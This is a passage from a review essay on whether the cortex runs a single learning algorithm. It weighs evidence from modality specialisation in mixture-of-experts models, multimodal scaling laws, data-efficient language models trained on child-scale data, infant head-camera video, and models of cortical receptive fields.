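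Gradient descent trains the router together with the experts. Without correction, the router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained. To prevent this, some engineers add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. Others give each expert a bias, a number that raises its score when it gets too few tokens.

### Experts that favour one modality

Tong and colleagues trained a mixture of experts on a trillion tokens and then counted how often the router selected each expert for text and for images. They gave every expert a score,

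S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image)

where each R is the expert's selection rate for that kind of token. An expert with a rate of 9% for text and 3% for images scores 0.5. They classed experts above 0.5 as text experts, those below −0.5 as vision experts, and the rest as mixed. Most were text experts. These dominated the early layers, while later layers contained more vision and mixed experts. The vision experts were largely the same ones whether the model was describing images or generating them.

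Nobody had assigned these experts to a modality, but the setup may have encouraged them to specialise. The model had a load-balancing penalty and a modality-specific expert alongside the ones the router could choose. Text arrived as simple vectors for word pieces, whereas images had already passed through SigLIP 2, whose weights stayed frozen. With so much visual processing already done, the early layers may have needed few vision experts. The training objectives also differed. The model predicted the next token for text, while for images it learned to predict how to remove random noise from vectors. Some experts may therefore have specialised in a task or a data format rather than in vision itself.

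Similar patterns have appeared in other models. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes a model, Aria, whose experts came to specialize in particular modalities although its router took no account of modality. *MoEMB* (2026) reports strong separation between modalities in early layers that fades in deeper ones, where all modalities converge on a small set of shared experts. Photographs and videos used largely the same experts, but scanned documents used different ones, so the split was not simply between images and text.

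Which modality gets more experts varies between models. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, found two clear groups of experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, one of which processed almost nothing but image tokens. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, corrected for the much larger number of image tokens and counted 983 experts in Qwen3-VL that worked almost only on images and 89 that worked almost only on text. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, they counted 292 for images and 521 for text.

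Some models hardly separate the modalities. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained mixtures of experts from scratch on text, images and sound. They scored how differently the modalities used the experts, from 0 (identical use) to 1 (no overlap). Their largest model scored about 0.003 for text and images, while the models that Ge and colleagues studied scored between 0.2 and 0.5. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that load balancing spread the tokens evenly. Each layer also had only 16 experts to route between, which may have left less room to specialise. Specialisation can arise within one design, but whether it does depends on the design's details.

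### Removing the experts

A router may send many tokens to an expert that the model could do without. Ge and colleagues tested this by removing experts from three released models. In Qwen3-VL, they found 727 experts, 12% of the total, that the router chose often for image tokens and rarely for text tokens. These experts accounted for a quarter of all selections for image tokens. When the researchers removed all 727 and let the router send their tokens to the next-best experts, accuracy on five tests of visual perception fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It fell by 2.4 points when they removed the same number of experts at random.

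They then silenced every expert, but only at the positions of image tokens. Qwen3-VL lost 3 points, compared with 45 when they silenced every expert at the text positions. Kimi-VL, another of the three models, gave similar results. Gemma 4 lost 25.5 points at image positions and 37 at text positions, so it relied on its experts for images much more than the other two did. In all three models, reading text inside a picture depended on the experts at image positions. Image encoders had already processed the pictures before they reached these layers, which may help explain why silencing the experts at image positions had so little effect on two of the models.

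Much of the specialisation in Kimi-VL comes from load balancing, which the model does by giving each expert a bias. When Ge and colleagues set these biases to zero, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53 and the model performed about as well as before. They suggest that because image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, the easiest way to keep every expert in use is to spread the image tokens over experts that process no text.

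Ge and colleagues also imitated blindness by training Qwen3-VL on text alone for 1,200 steps, to see whether text would take over the image experts as Braille seems to take over visual cortex. With a penalty for uneven use, the share of text selections going to those experts rose from 2.7% to at most 4.5%. Balancing by bias raised it to 11.3%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting text and left its vision scores about the same. The evidence from blind people is stronger, because their Braille reading depends on the visual cortex it activates, whereas the models mostly did not depend on the experts that images activated.

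### How much data each modality needs

When modalities share a network, they also have to share its size. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, engineers can train a larger network on less data or a smaller one on more, and one combination gives the best predictions. To find it, researchers train networks of several sizes with the same budget, fit a curve to the errors and take its lowest point. They repeat this with larger budgets and usually find that the best values follow power laws in the amount of computation, C:

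N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

Tong and colleagues found that in dense models, which have no routed experts, the best amount of training data grows faster with computation for images than for language. The exponent was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for images, so a model given ten times the computation should train on 3.4 times as much text and 4.3 times as many image tokens.

The exponents also show how the need for data grows with the size of the network. If N grows as Cᵃ and D as Cᵇ, then D grows as N to the power b/a, which is 0.53 / 0.47 = 1.13 for language and 0.63 / 0.37 = 1.70 for images. The ratio of image data to text data therefore grows as N to the power 0.57. If a network with 1 billion weights did best with equal amounts of both, one with 100 billion would need about 14 times as much image data as text, because 100 to the power 0.57 is about 14. Anyone training it would have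 to give it too few images or more text than is efficient.

Mixtures of experts reduced this conflict. Their data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for images, and by the same arithmetic the ratio would grow about fivefold instead of 14-fold. Moving each of the dense models' exponents 0.02 towards the other would have about the same effect, so small errors in the fitted curves could greatly change the 14-fold figure.

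Khandelwal and colleagues found no such difference between text and images. They carried out 268 training runs, with models of up to 8.3 billion weights, and fitted an equation for the prediction error L of each modality. Without the terms they added for repeated data and for interference between modalities, it is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the errors from too few weights and too little data. The best balance between weights and data gives a = β / (α + β). For sound, α was 0.32 and β was 0.52, so a is 0.62 and b is 0.38. The error from too little data shrinks faster than the error from too few weights, so extra computation is better spent mostly on a larger network. For text and images, a and b were both about 0.5.

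The result for sound is less certain than the one for text. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the equation several times, leaving out one model size each time, β for sound averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.17. That range includes values at which sound would need no special balance. An earlier audio study that they cite found the opposite, with data growing faster than weights.

### Why the studies disagree

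Two more studies add to the conflicting evidence. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that process text and images together from the first layer with networks that first give images layers of their own. Both kinds did equally well with the same computation, but the first kind needed fewer weights. The best balance between weights and data was much like that of ordinary language models and varied slightly with the modality and the dataset. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained mixtures of experts on plain image patches with no pretrained encoder, and found that increasing network size helped more than adding data for both text and images.

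The table shows the data exponent, b, from each study. A higher number means that more of any extra computation should go into data.

| Study | What the image figure measures | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Removing noise from encoded images | 0.53 | 0.63 | – |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Removing noise from encoded images | 0.59 | 0.64 | – |
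| Shukor and colleagues | One combined error, in models that produce only text | – | 0.47 | – |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Predicting image tokens and the text that goes with them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Wu and colleagues | Error on data that combines images and text | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 | – |

The exponents for text alone range from 0.35 to 0.59, a spread more than twice the 0.10 gap between text and images in Tong and colleagues' dense models. Differences between studies affect the exponents more than modality does.

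The input stage is one likely cause. D counts tokens, but a token can be a vector from a pretrained encoder, a patch of raw pixels or an entry in a fixed list of image pieces. These contain different amounts of information, and some have already been processed much more than others. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their exponents probably depend on their tokenizers and on their use of next-token prediction.

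The results also depend on the task. In Khandelwal and colleagues' main analysis, text appeared to interfere with learning about images. When they analysed two tasks separately, they found that text helped the models describe images but hurt their ability to generate them. A study that scores only descriptions and one that scores only generated images could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether text helps or hurts learning about images.

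Even with the same modality and the same encoder, the kind of data makes a large difference. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) compared pictures with short captions to web documents that mix text and pictures. The exponent for how quickly the error fell with more data was 0.89 for captions and 0.63 for documents. One token of earlier training on plain text helped as much as 1.34 tokens of mixed documents, but only as much as 0.013 caption tokens. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the data exponent for images rose from 0.31 to 0.38 just because they used more image data relative to text.

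These exponents describe a whole setup, including the tokenizer, the objective and the data, so they aren't properties of vision or hearing themselves. Tong and colleagues' results and Khandelwal and colleagues' balanced exponents are therefore equally weak evidence on whether vision needs a different kind of learner, though the former suggest it does and the latter that it doesn't.

Evidence about other settings is also mixed. Khandelwal and colleagues tried three learning rates and three batch sizes (the amount of data processed before each update) on their smallest and largest models. The same combination was best or close to best for text, images and sound, but they tried only widely spaced values, so they could have missed smaller differences. Tong and colleagues found that using smaller experts stopped improving performance on images once each expert was about a quarter the size of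 a standard per-position network, while performance on text kept improving down to about a sixteenth.

Researchers also disagree about how much sharing weights hurts performance. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a modality supplying a tenth of the training tokens gets the equivalent of 66% of the shared network's weights if it is text, 47% if it is images and only 19% if it is sound. Tong and colleagues' dense multimodal model, which had separate per-position networks, predicted text as well as a text-only model. They attribute much of the usual decline in text prediction to image captions, whose style differs from that of ordinary text, and found that adding video without captions did no harm.

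### One design with many specialists

Specialised experts fit Byrnes's reply to sceptics, that one learning algorithm can learn to do very different jobs. All the experts in a layer start with the same layout, random weights and the same learning rule, yet they can come to handle different kinds of input. The analogy with cortical areas is loose, though, because a router can send any token to any expert, whereas signals from the eyes reach visual cortex along wiring that is largely in place before the animal first sees.

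Mixture-of-Transformers is closer to the cortex in this respect. A token's modality determines which weights process it, each set of weights has the same layout and learning rule, and the sets exchange information as they work. This is very close to Byrnes's version of uniformity. The design's advantage over a fully shared network shows that full sharing is not the most efficient use of computation. A uniform cortex also has separate weights, so its defenders would expect separation to help, although a critic could take the result as a sign that vision and language are different problems that need different machinery.

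Neither finding helps decide whether the cortex runs one algorithm or several, because both findings are about equally likely either way (in the terms of the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Specialised areas are expected in both cases, since a cortex with one algorithm would develop them through learning and a cortex with many would have them from the start. Nearly all these experiments compared one copy of a design with several copies of the same design and, like the earlier demonstrations, used only gradient descent. A more useful test would give each modality its own layout or learning rule and compare the result with copies of a single good design, using the same number of weights and the same amount of data and computation.

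Liang and colleagues came closest to such a test. In a preliminary experiment, they added a four-expert mixture to only the text part of their model. The model got better at text and no worse at generating images, which hints that different layouts may suit different modalities. But the change also gave the text part more weights, and the number of experts could count as a setting that can vary across a uniform cortex.

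## Comparisons of training data with what children receive

Most of the networks described so far learned from far more text, or far more labelled photographs, than any child encounters. A sceptic can accept that one design handles every modality but argue that enough data will make up for a badly suited design. The sceptic can add that the cortex learns from much less data, so it probably has structure built in for each task.

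Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among about a million candidates (2²⁰), and each example rules out half of those that remain. It needs 20 examples. A specialised learner that starts with about a thousand candidates (2¹⁰) that include the right rule needs only ten. After 1,000 examples both have found the rule, but after 12 the general learner still has 256 candidates left. Success with plentiful data therefore doesn't show which kind of learner the cortex is. But a learner could also need fewer examples because it gets more out of each one, chooses examples that rule out more candidates, or receives a more informative answer each time. None of these requires different mechanisms for vision and language.

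### Words and bytes

A child has heard about 50 million words by age five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At the same rate, the child will have heard 100 million by age ten. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child. Recent models get even more. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a 2025 family of language models, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what the child hears by age ten. But Qwen3's text covers more than 100 languages, computer code and a lot of science, so the ratio overstates how much text a model needs to learn one language.

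Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting words leaves out most of what a child receives. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. In later talks LeCun assumed 1 byte per second per fibre instead of 10, which made the two amounts about equal.

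The table extends this estimate to age ten and compares it with Qwen3's training data. It assumes 12 waking hours a day after age four, which brings the total to 42,000 hours. It also assumes 4.57 bytes per token, the English average for Llama 3's tokenizer.

| What is counted | Child by age ten | Qwen3 | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | Qwen3, 270,000 times |
| Bytes, with vision at 10 bytes per fibre per second | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Child, 18 times |
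| Bytes, with vision at 1 byte per fibre per second | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Child, 1.8 times |
| Bytes, with vision as compressed video at 1 megabit per second | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Qwen3, 9 times |

The last three rows describe the same ten years of seeing, yet the child's total varies by a factor of 160. Much of what the eye sends is redundant, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, and video compression removes a lot of this repetition. Text is redundant too, and a good language model can compress it about tenfold, which would make the two amounts in the last row roughly equal again.

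It isn't clear that children learn to see from fewer images than neural networks do. People move their eyes about three times a second, which adds up to about 450 million glances by age ten. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest Vision Transformer was trained on 303 million photographs. But a child's glances are much less varied than those photographs, and hardly any come with a label.

LeCun's estimate is a weaker answer for language. Children blind from birth receive none of the visual bytes and still learn to speak fluently. They also hear, touch and move, so they learn from more than text, but their success makes it hard to argue that vision makes up for the trillions of words children never receive.

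### Language from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how far better learning methods can close the gap between the number of words language models train on and the number children receive. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a mixture of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text. Since the third round, in 2025, entrants may run a model through its training text only about ten times.

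One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys on the table are old" and "The keys on the table is old". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the first three rounds and related experiments. The best model, GPT-BERT, got 81% of pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time.

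Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of these small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Trillions of extra words evidently add little to the grammatical knowledge that BLiMP tests. The small models still scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks.

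Language models trained on child-sized amounts of text also did badly on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who can swim is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's "is" to the front. A simpler rule, which moves whichever of "can" and "is" comes first, would produce "Can the boy who swim is hungry?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples that would rule out such simple rules, and must therefore be born with constraints on grammar. Models with the GPT-2 design did little better than chance on question formation, and training on 50 million words helped no more than training on 10 million. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument. They add that the failures don't show that innate grammar is necessary, since the tests cover only the models tried so far.

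The third round's results suggest how much a change to a general learner can save. GPT-BERT is a transformer trained with two objectives at once: predicting the next token from the earlier ones, and filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The organisers trained it and GPT-2 on the same text. These are the average scores on language tasks:

| Network | 10 million words | 100 million words |
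|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Some of this may be due to tuning, since the organisers call their GPT-2 training naive and used a peak learning rate 140 times lower than GPT-BERT's. Rothermel and colleagues' correction of the frozen-transformer results is a reason to be cautious about such a difference in learning rates. Still, a tenfold saving in data from changes that have nothing to do with grammar counts against the view that only specialised structure can save data.

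The winning entries also used general methods, with no rules of grammar built in. The winner trained on 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing, though it didn't beat GPT-BERT. The winner trained on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden tokens, and the ones it predicted worst were hidden more often. A mixture of experts won a separate prize for resembling people, judged on measures such as how well a model predicts people's reading times.

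*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), an entry to the fourth round, did add some structure. Some attention operations in its transformer pass on how two tokens are related instead of what they contain. Trained on 100 million words, the larger of the model's two versions beat GPT-2, the weakest baseline, on eight of nine tests. Relations matter in vision and planning as well as in language, so a uniform cortex could have this structure everywhere. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate contest with 18 teams, in which encoder-only models won all three tracks. These models read text in both directions, which is also a general design choice.

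Adding images to the training text has not helped networks learn language much so far. The third round's two baselines trained on both images and text scored 55.8 and 54.7 on the language tasks, about the same as GPT-2 trained on text alone. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, note that no entry trained with images had beaten such baselines, and they have dropped the separate track for those entries. If children learn language from few words because they also see, training on images has not yet given these networks the same advantage.

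The contest differs from childhood in several ways. A model that reads 100 million words ten times trains on a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once, although memory may replay some of it. The GPT-BERT entry that scored 86% on BLiMP took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection that a much larger language model wrote. Text is also a tidier input than speech. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) tested models that read strings of symbols for speech sounds. On tests of meaning, models given added marks for rhythm and intonation matched and sometimes beat models that read ordinary spelling, but their input was still clean symbols rather than sound.

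### Video from children's head cameras

The SAYCam collection has about 500 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained standard networks, including vision transformers, on 200 hours from one of these children, without labels. Across a range of visual tasks, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet.

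The same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of one child's video to study how words get their meanings. One network turned each video frame into a vector, and another did the same for whatever someone was saying at the time. Training pulled the vectors of matching frames and utterances together and pushed mismatched ones apart. The researchers then gave the system a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With photographs of objects from a different collection, it was right about 35% of the time.

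In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the study with all three children, using speech recognition software to transcribe the rest of the recordings. They replaced the original convolutional image network with a vision transformer and tried three combinations of language network and objective. The system learned words from each child's recordings, and the choice of network made only a modest difference. This suggests that such word learning doesn't need a specialised design.

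A harder test gave a much worse result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard types of network on 863 hours of video from a newer collection, BabyView. They tested the networks on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using new pictures, both realistic and cartoon. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where chance is 50%. The same two designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

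The main difficulty seems to be that people often talk about things the child isn't looking at. Lin and colleagues measured how closely the words fit the pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.916 for the captioned photographs and 0.012 for the children's video. To test whether this matters, they swapped captions at random between photographs. With three-quarters of the captions shuffled, the better network still scored 61.2%, so it tolerated a lot of noise, but with all of them shuffled it fell to chance. The video networks learned something about words and images separately, but failed to learn the connection between them. For example, a text network trained only on the transcripts scored 72.4% on tests of language alone.

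*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) found that a model trained on SAYCam, which shows four homes from a baby's height, did very poorly on first-person video of adults from 74 sites. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast with Vong and Lake, who mostly used frames from the same children's homes. So far these systems have mainly learned to recognise familiar objects, such as the family's own ball, which is much easier than knowing what "ball" means.

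Learning about space and movement has gone better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained vision transformers on 868 hours of BabyView. The network receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the remaining patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show how things have moved.

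Once the network is trained, the researchers get answers from it by changing its input slightly. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one patch of the cup and see which other parts of the predicted picture move with it. With this method, the network followed movement and separated objects almost as well as systems trained with human labels. When it could compare views from two cameras, it correctly judged which of two points was farther away in more than 90% of cases.

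Training on 132 hours of video from a single child worked about as well, even when the network saw the video only once and roughly in order of the child's age. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites similar earlier work in which a network that saw a video stream once, with a small memory for replay, was competitive with networks trained in the usual way, on repeated passes. So at least for vision, networks can learn from a single pass, which BabyLM models have not had to do.

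Aw and colleagues see their system as a compromise. They argue that scale is enough when data is abundant, but that built-in structure is the right design when data is limited. They use a standard vision transformer and add structure through the training objective and the procedures for querying the network. Both matter, and results were substantially worse when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames. The objective need not be specific to vision, since predicting what changes from what stays the same could also be useful for hearing or touch. The querying procedures are specific to vision, because the researchers designed them to measure movement, depth and objects. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired equivalent procedures into the brain, but leave open whether children learn them. If the procedures are innate and located in the visual cortex, they would be an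 exception to cortical uniformity.

### Convolution and small image collections

Convolutional networks provide a simpler example of structure that helps when data is limited. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random samples of Google's labelled photographs. With 9 million photographs, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than the convolutional ResNet-50, which needs similar computation. With 90 million or more, the transformer did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. (Convolutional networks caught up again once people trained them at the largest scales.)

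A convolutional network needs fewer training examples in large part because it uses the same detectors across the whole picture. Once it learns to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one in any other. With enough examples this advantage matters less, and a network that isn't limited to small neighbourhoods of pixels can perform better.

Better training can make up for part of the missing structure. In 2021 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs alone and reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' network of the same size. They left the layout unchanged and relied largely on stronger random distortions of the training pictures. But choosing those distortions also requires knowledge about images, such as the fact that cropping or recolouring a picture of a cat doesn't change which animal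 it shows.

The cortex could use only some of the features that make convolution efficient. No known mechanism copies the strength of a synapse from one part of the visual field to all the others. But most connections in the cortex are short, which suits touch and hearing as well as sight, because signals from neighbouring points on the skin and at neighbouring sound frequencies also tend to be correlated. A preference for nearby inputs could therefore reduce the data needed for learning in many areas of a uniform cortex. It is less obvious that this preference would help with planning or grammar.

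### Innate knowledge and evolution as pretraining

Children may learn efficiently because the cortex has innate knowledge about particular domains, or because evolution has in effect pretrained it. Either explanation counts against a uniform cortex that learns from scratch. The other usual explanations are a better general learning rule, actively chosen experience and better training signals, all of which are compatible with such a cortex.

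The case for innate knowledge rests largely on how early infants seem to understand facts about objects, such as that they hold together and continue to exist when hidden. But Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Aw and colleagues' network made 80% of its eventual progress in judging depth within the first 4.6% of its training, and in predicting simple physical interactions within the first 8.7%. By their conversion, those are about four and eight days of a child's waking life. They warn that such figures depend partly on how hard each test is, and the network benefited from their questioning procedures. Even so, the results weaken the inference that early knowledge is innate.

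Innate knowledge could also be outside the cortex. A foal walks within hours of birth, and Byrnes would attribute this to the brainstem, which has its own circuits for vision and movement. So an innate skill is evidence against a uniform cortex only if the cortex produces it.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known case for evolution's contribution in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that animals learn quickly because most of their behaviour comes from wiring shaped by evolution, not from learning. The genome is too small to specify this wiring synapse by synapse. A human brain has around 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Naming the target of each synapse takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹, so a complete list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which has 3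 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. The genome can therefore only encode wiring that follows compact rules, a limit Zador called the genomic bottleneck.

In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether useful wiring can be that compact. They trained a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They compressed several standard networks by factors of hundreds or more, and before any training of their own, some of the resulting networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On the more complex problems, the compressed wiring also helped networks learn new tasks.

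This strengthens Marcus and colleagues' reply to the argument that the genome is too small to specify varied cortical circuits. A compact set of rules can encode a skill, at least in small networks. But a general learning rule would fit in the genome even more easily, so the genome's limited size doesn't favour either view.

Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" for the cortex because a pretrained network produces useful outputs from the start, and a cortex that learns from scratch does not. He thinks Zador is mistaken to discuss the brain as a whole, without considering that the cortex might learn nearly everything while the brainstem learns very little. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control the movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond.

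Byrnes also bases an argument on granule cells, tiny, numerous neurons in an input layer of many cortical areas. They seem to combine nearby signals in many different ways, and Byrnes thinks chance determines exactly which signals each cell combines. If so, the combinations differ from one individual to another, and evolution can't prepare the next layer to interpret them. The direct evidence comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different wiring in a comparable structure. Byrnes isn't sure that the same is true of vertebrates, and some cortical areas lack these cells, so the argument is suggestive at best.

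The disagreement is only about whether evolution supplies the cortex with useful starting weights. Byrnes denies that it does, but accepts that the cortex's innate learning rule, wiring plan and settings could make learning faster. Learning from scratch doesn't imply that the cortex runs one algorithm, since, as Byrnes notes, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms could still learn from scratch.

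### Better learning rules, experience and feedback

GPT-BERT's results show that general learners can differ a lot in how much data they need. Nothing suggests that engineers have found the most efficient one, since for years they could get better results by adding more data. Bazin and colleagues have another reason to think that children learn differently. Training on speech to children gave the models no consistent advantage over training on written prose, even though the speech is simpler. Models with the GPT-2 design scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Either ordinary prose is just as informative for a network, or children use something in the conversations that the models can't.

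If the cortex has a better general learning rule, its algorithm is not a transformer trained by backpropagation, and Karpathy's suggestion that evolution and engineers found much the same thing is wrong in an important respect. The cortex could still run one algorithm, because it could use the better rule in every area. The argument that general learners exist would also still hold.

Children also choose much of their experience, while a network trained on head-camera video only receives the results of another learner's choices. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around a patterned drum while its movements carried a second kitten in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. Lin and colleagues list the effects of the learner's own actions among the things their networks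 lack, along with cues such as pointing and gaze. A baby who follows a parent's gaze to the ball before hearing "ball" gets a much better example of the word than a network gets from one frame among thousands.

Feedback may also help children learn from less data, but the evidence from networks is still thin. In BabyLM's third round, the winning system in the interactive learning track wrote endings to stories, and a larger language model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The system averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 that GPT-2 averaged without feedback. A parent's reactions and children's evolved reward signals may well be more informative than a score for a story.

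## Comparisons between networks and recordings from the cortex

Networks that match people's performance may still work differently inside, so researchers also compare the units of trained networks with recordings from the brain. If one learning algorithm shaped the whole cortex, a good model of that algorithm should develop units that respond like neurons in visual cortex when trained on images, and like neurons in auditory cortex when trained on sound.

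### One algorithm for sight, hearing and touch

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand, Andrew Ng and colleagues tested this idea on three senses by comparing receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it most strongly, such as a dark bar at one angle in one part of the view.

Their models had three stages. The first imitated the receptors in the eye, ear or skin. The second removed simple correlations from the data, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be equally bright, as a crude substitute for the processing between the receptors and the cortex. The third was a learning algorithm that received no labels. They tried five:

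- Sparse coding describes each input as a sum of a few features from a learned set.
- Independent component analysis looks for features that vary independently of one another.
- K-means sorts the inputs into clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a feature.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that reproduces its input from hidden units, few of which are active at once.
- A sparse restricted Boltzmann machine learns which inputs are probable, also with few active units.

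The images were patches from ten photographs of outdoor scenes, and the sounds were a mixture of speech and natural noises. The researchers collected the touch data themselves. Volunteers in blue latex gloves picked up objects dusted with white powder, using the same grips as macaques, in the same proportions, and a camera recorded where the powder stuck. The researchers collected 1,248 grasps, each of which took about four minutes.

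The table compares the learned features with recordings from monkeys and cats.

| Sense | What matched | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Small detectors for edges at particular angles, with realistic lengths and proportions | The preferred fineness of detail; too little variety of shape; no low-frequency "blobs", which are fields with a single excitatory region |
| Hearing | Wider frequency bands at higher pitches; a similar balance between rising and falling tones | Timing: the models preferred slow changes in a sound, while real neurons prefer an intermediate rate |
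| Touch | Fields confined to one finger, and larger on the palm; a realistic balance of excitation and inhibition | Not tested for timing, because the photographs recorded none |

Not every algorithm produces these features. Principal component analysis, a simpler method, produced touch fields that spread over several fingers.

Saxe and colleagues then altered the training data to imitate experiments on animals. Kittens raised in goggles that show them only one orientation develop unusually many neurons that respond to that orientation, and rats raised with a repeating tone develop unusually many that respond to its pitch. When surgeons joined the middle and ring fingers of adult owl monkeys, many neurons came to respond to both fingers. All five algorithms reproduced all three effects. To imitate the joined fingers, the researchers fused two fingers of the glove and collected 782 more grasps.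 The resulting receptive fields had a gap along the seam, unlike the monkeys', probably because the seam was set back and picked up little powder.

The monkeys with joined fingers are a useful case because they are very unlikely to have evolved a program for that condition. Their neurons must have adjusted to the new pattern of touch, and these algorithms adjusted in much the same way.

The researchers trained about 60,000 models and reported the best settings for each algorithm and sense. With so many attempts, some models would fit by luck. To check for this, they applied the settings that worked best for one sense to the other two. The fits got slightly worse, but broadly the same features matched. This check also helps the case for uniformity, because it limits how much of the success could come from tuning the settings separately for each sense.

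But none of the five algorithms did decisively better than the others. The experiment shows that one algorithm could produce the receptive fields of three senses. As with Cannell's similar argument, though, a different algorithm for each sense could also have produced them. Saxe and colleagues accept this and suggest that areas with different mechanisms could respond alike to new experience as long as each mechanism favours sparse activity.

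### Why the five algorithms agreed

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why such different methods produce similar results. Hebbian learning is the principle that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. They write a general version as

Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

Here x is the list of input activities, w is the list of synaptic strengths, and w·x is the neuron's total input. The function f combines how strongly the neuron fires at a given total input with how much its synapses change at a given firing rate. Sparse coding uses nonlinear firing and linear synaptic change, while independent component analysis uses linear firing and nonlinear synaptic change. Learning depends only on the combination f, so both are cases of the same rule, as are several standard models of how cortical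 synapses change.

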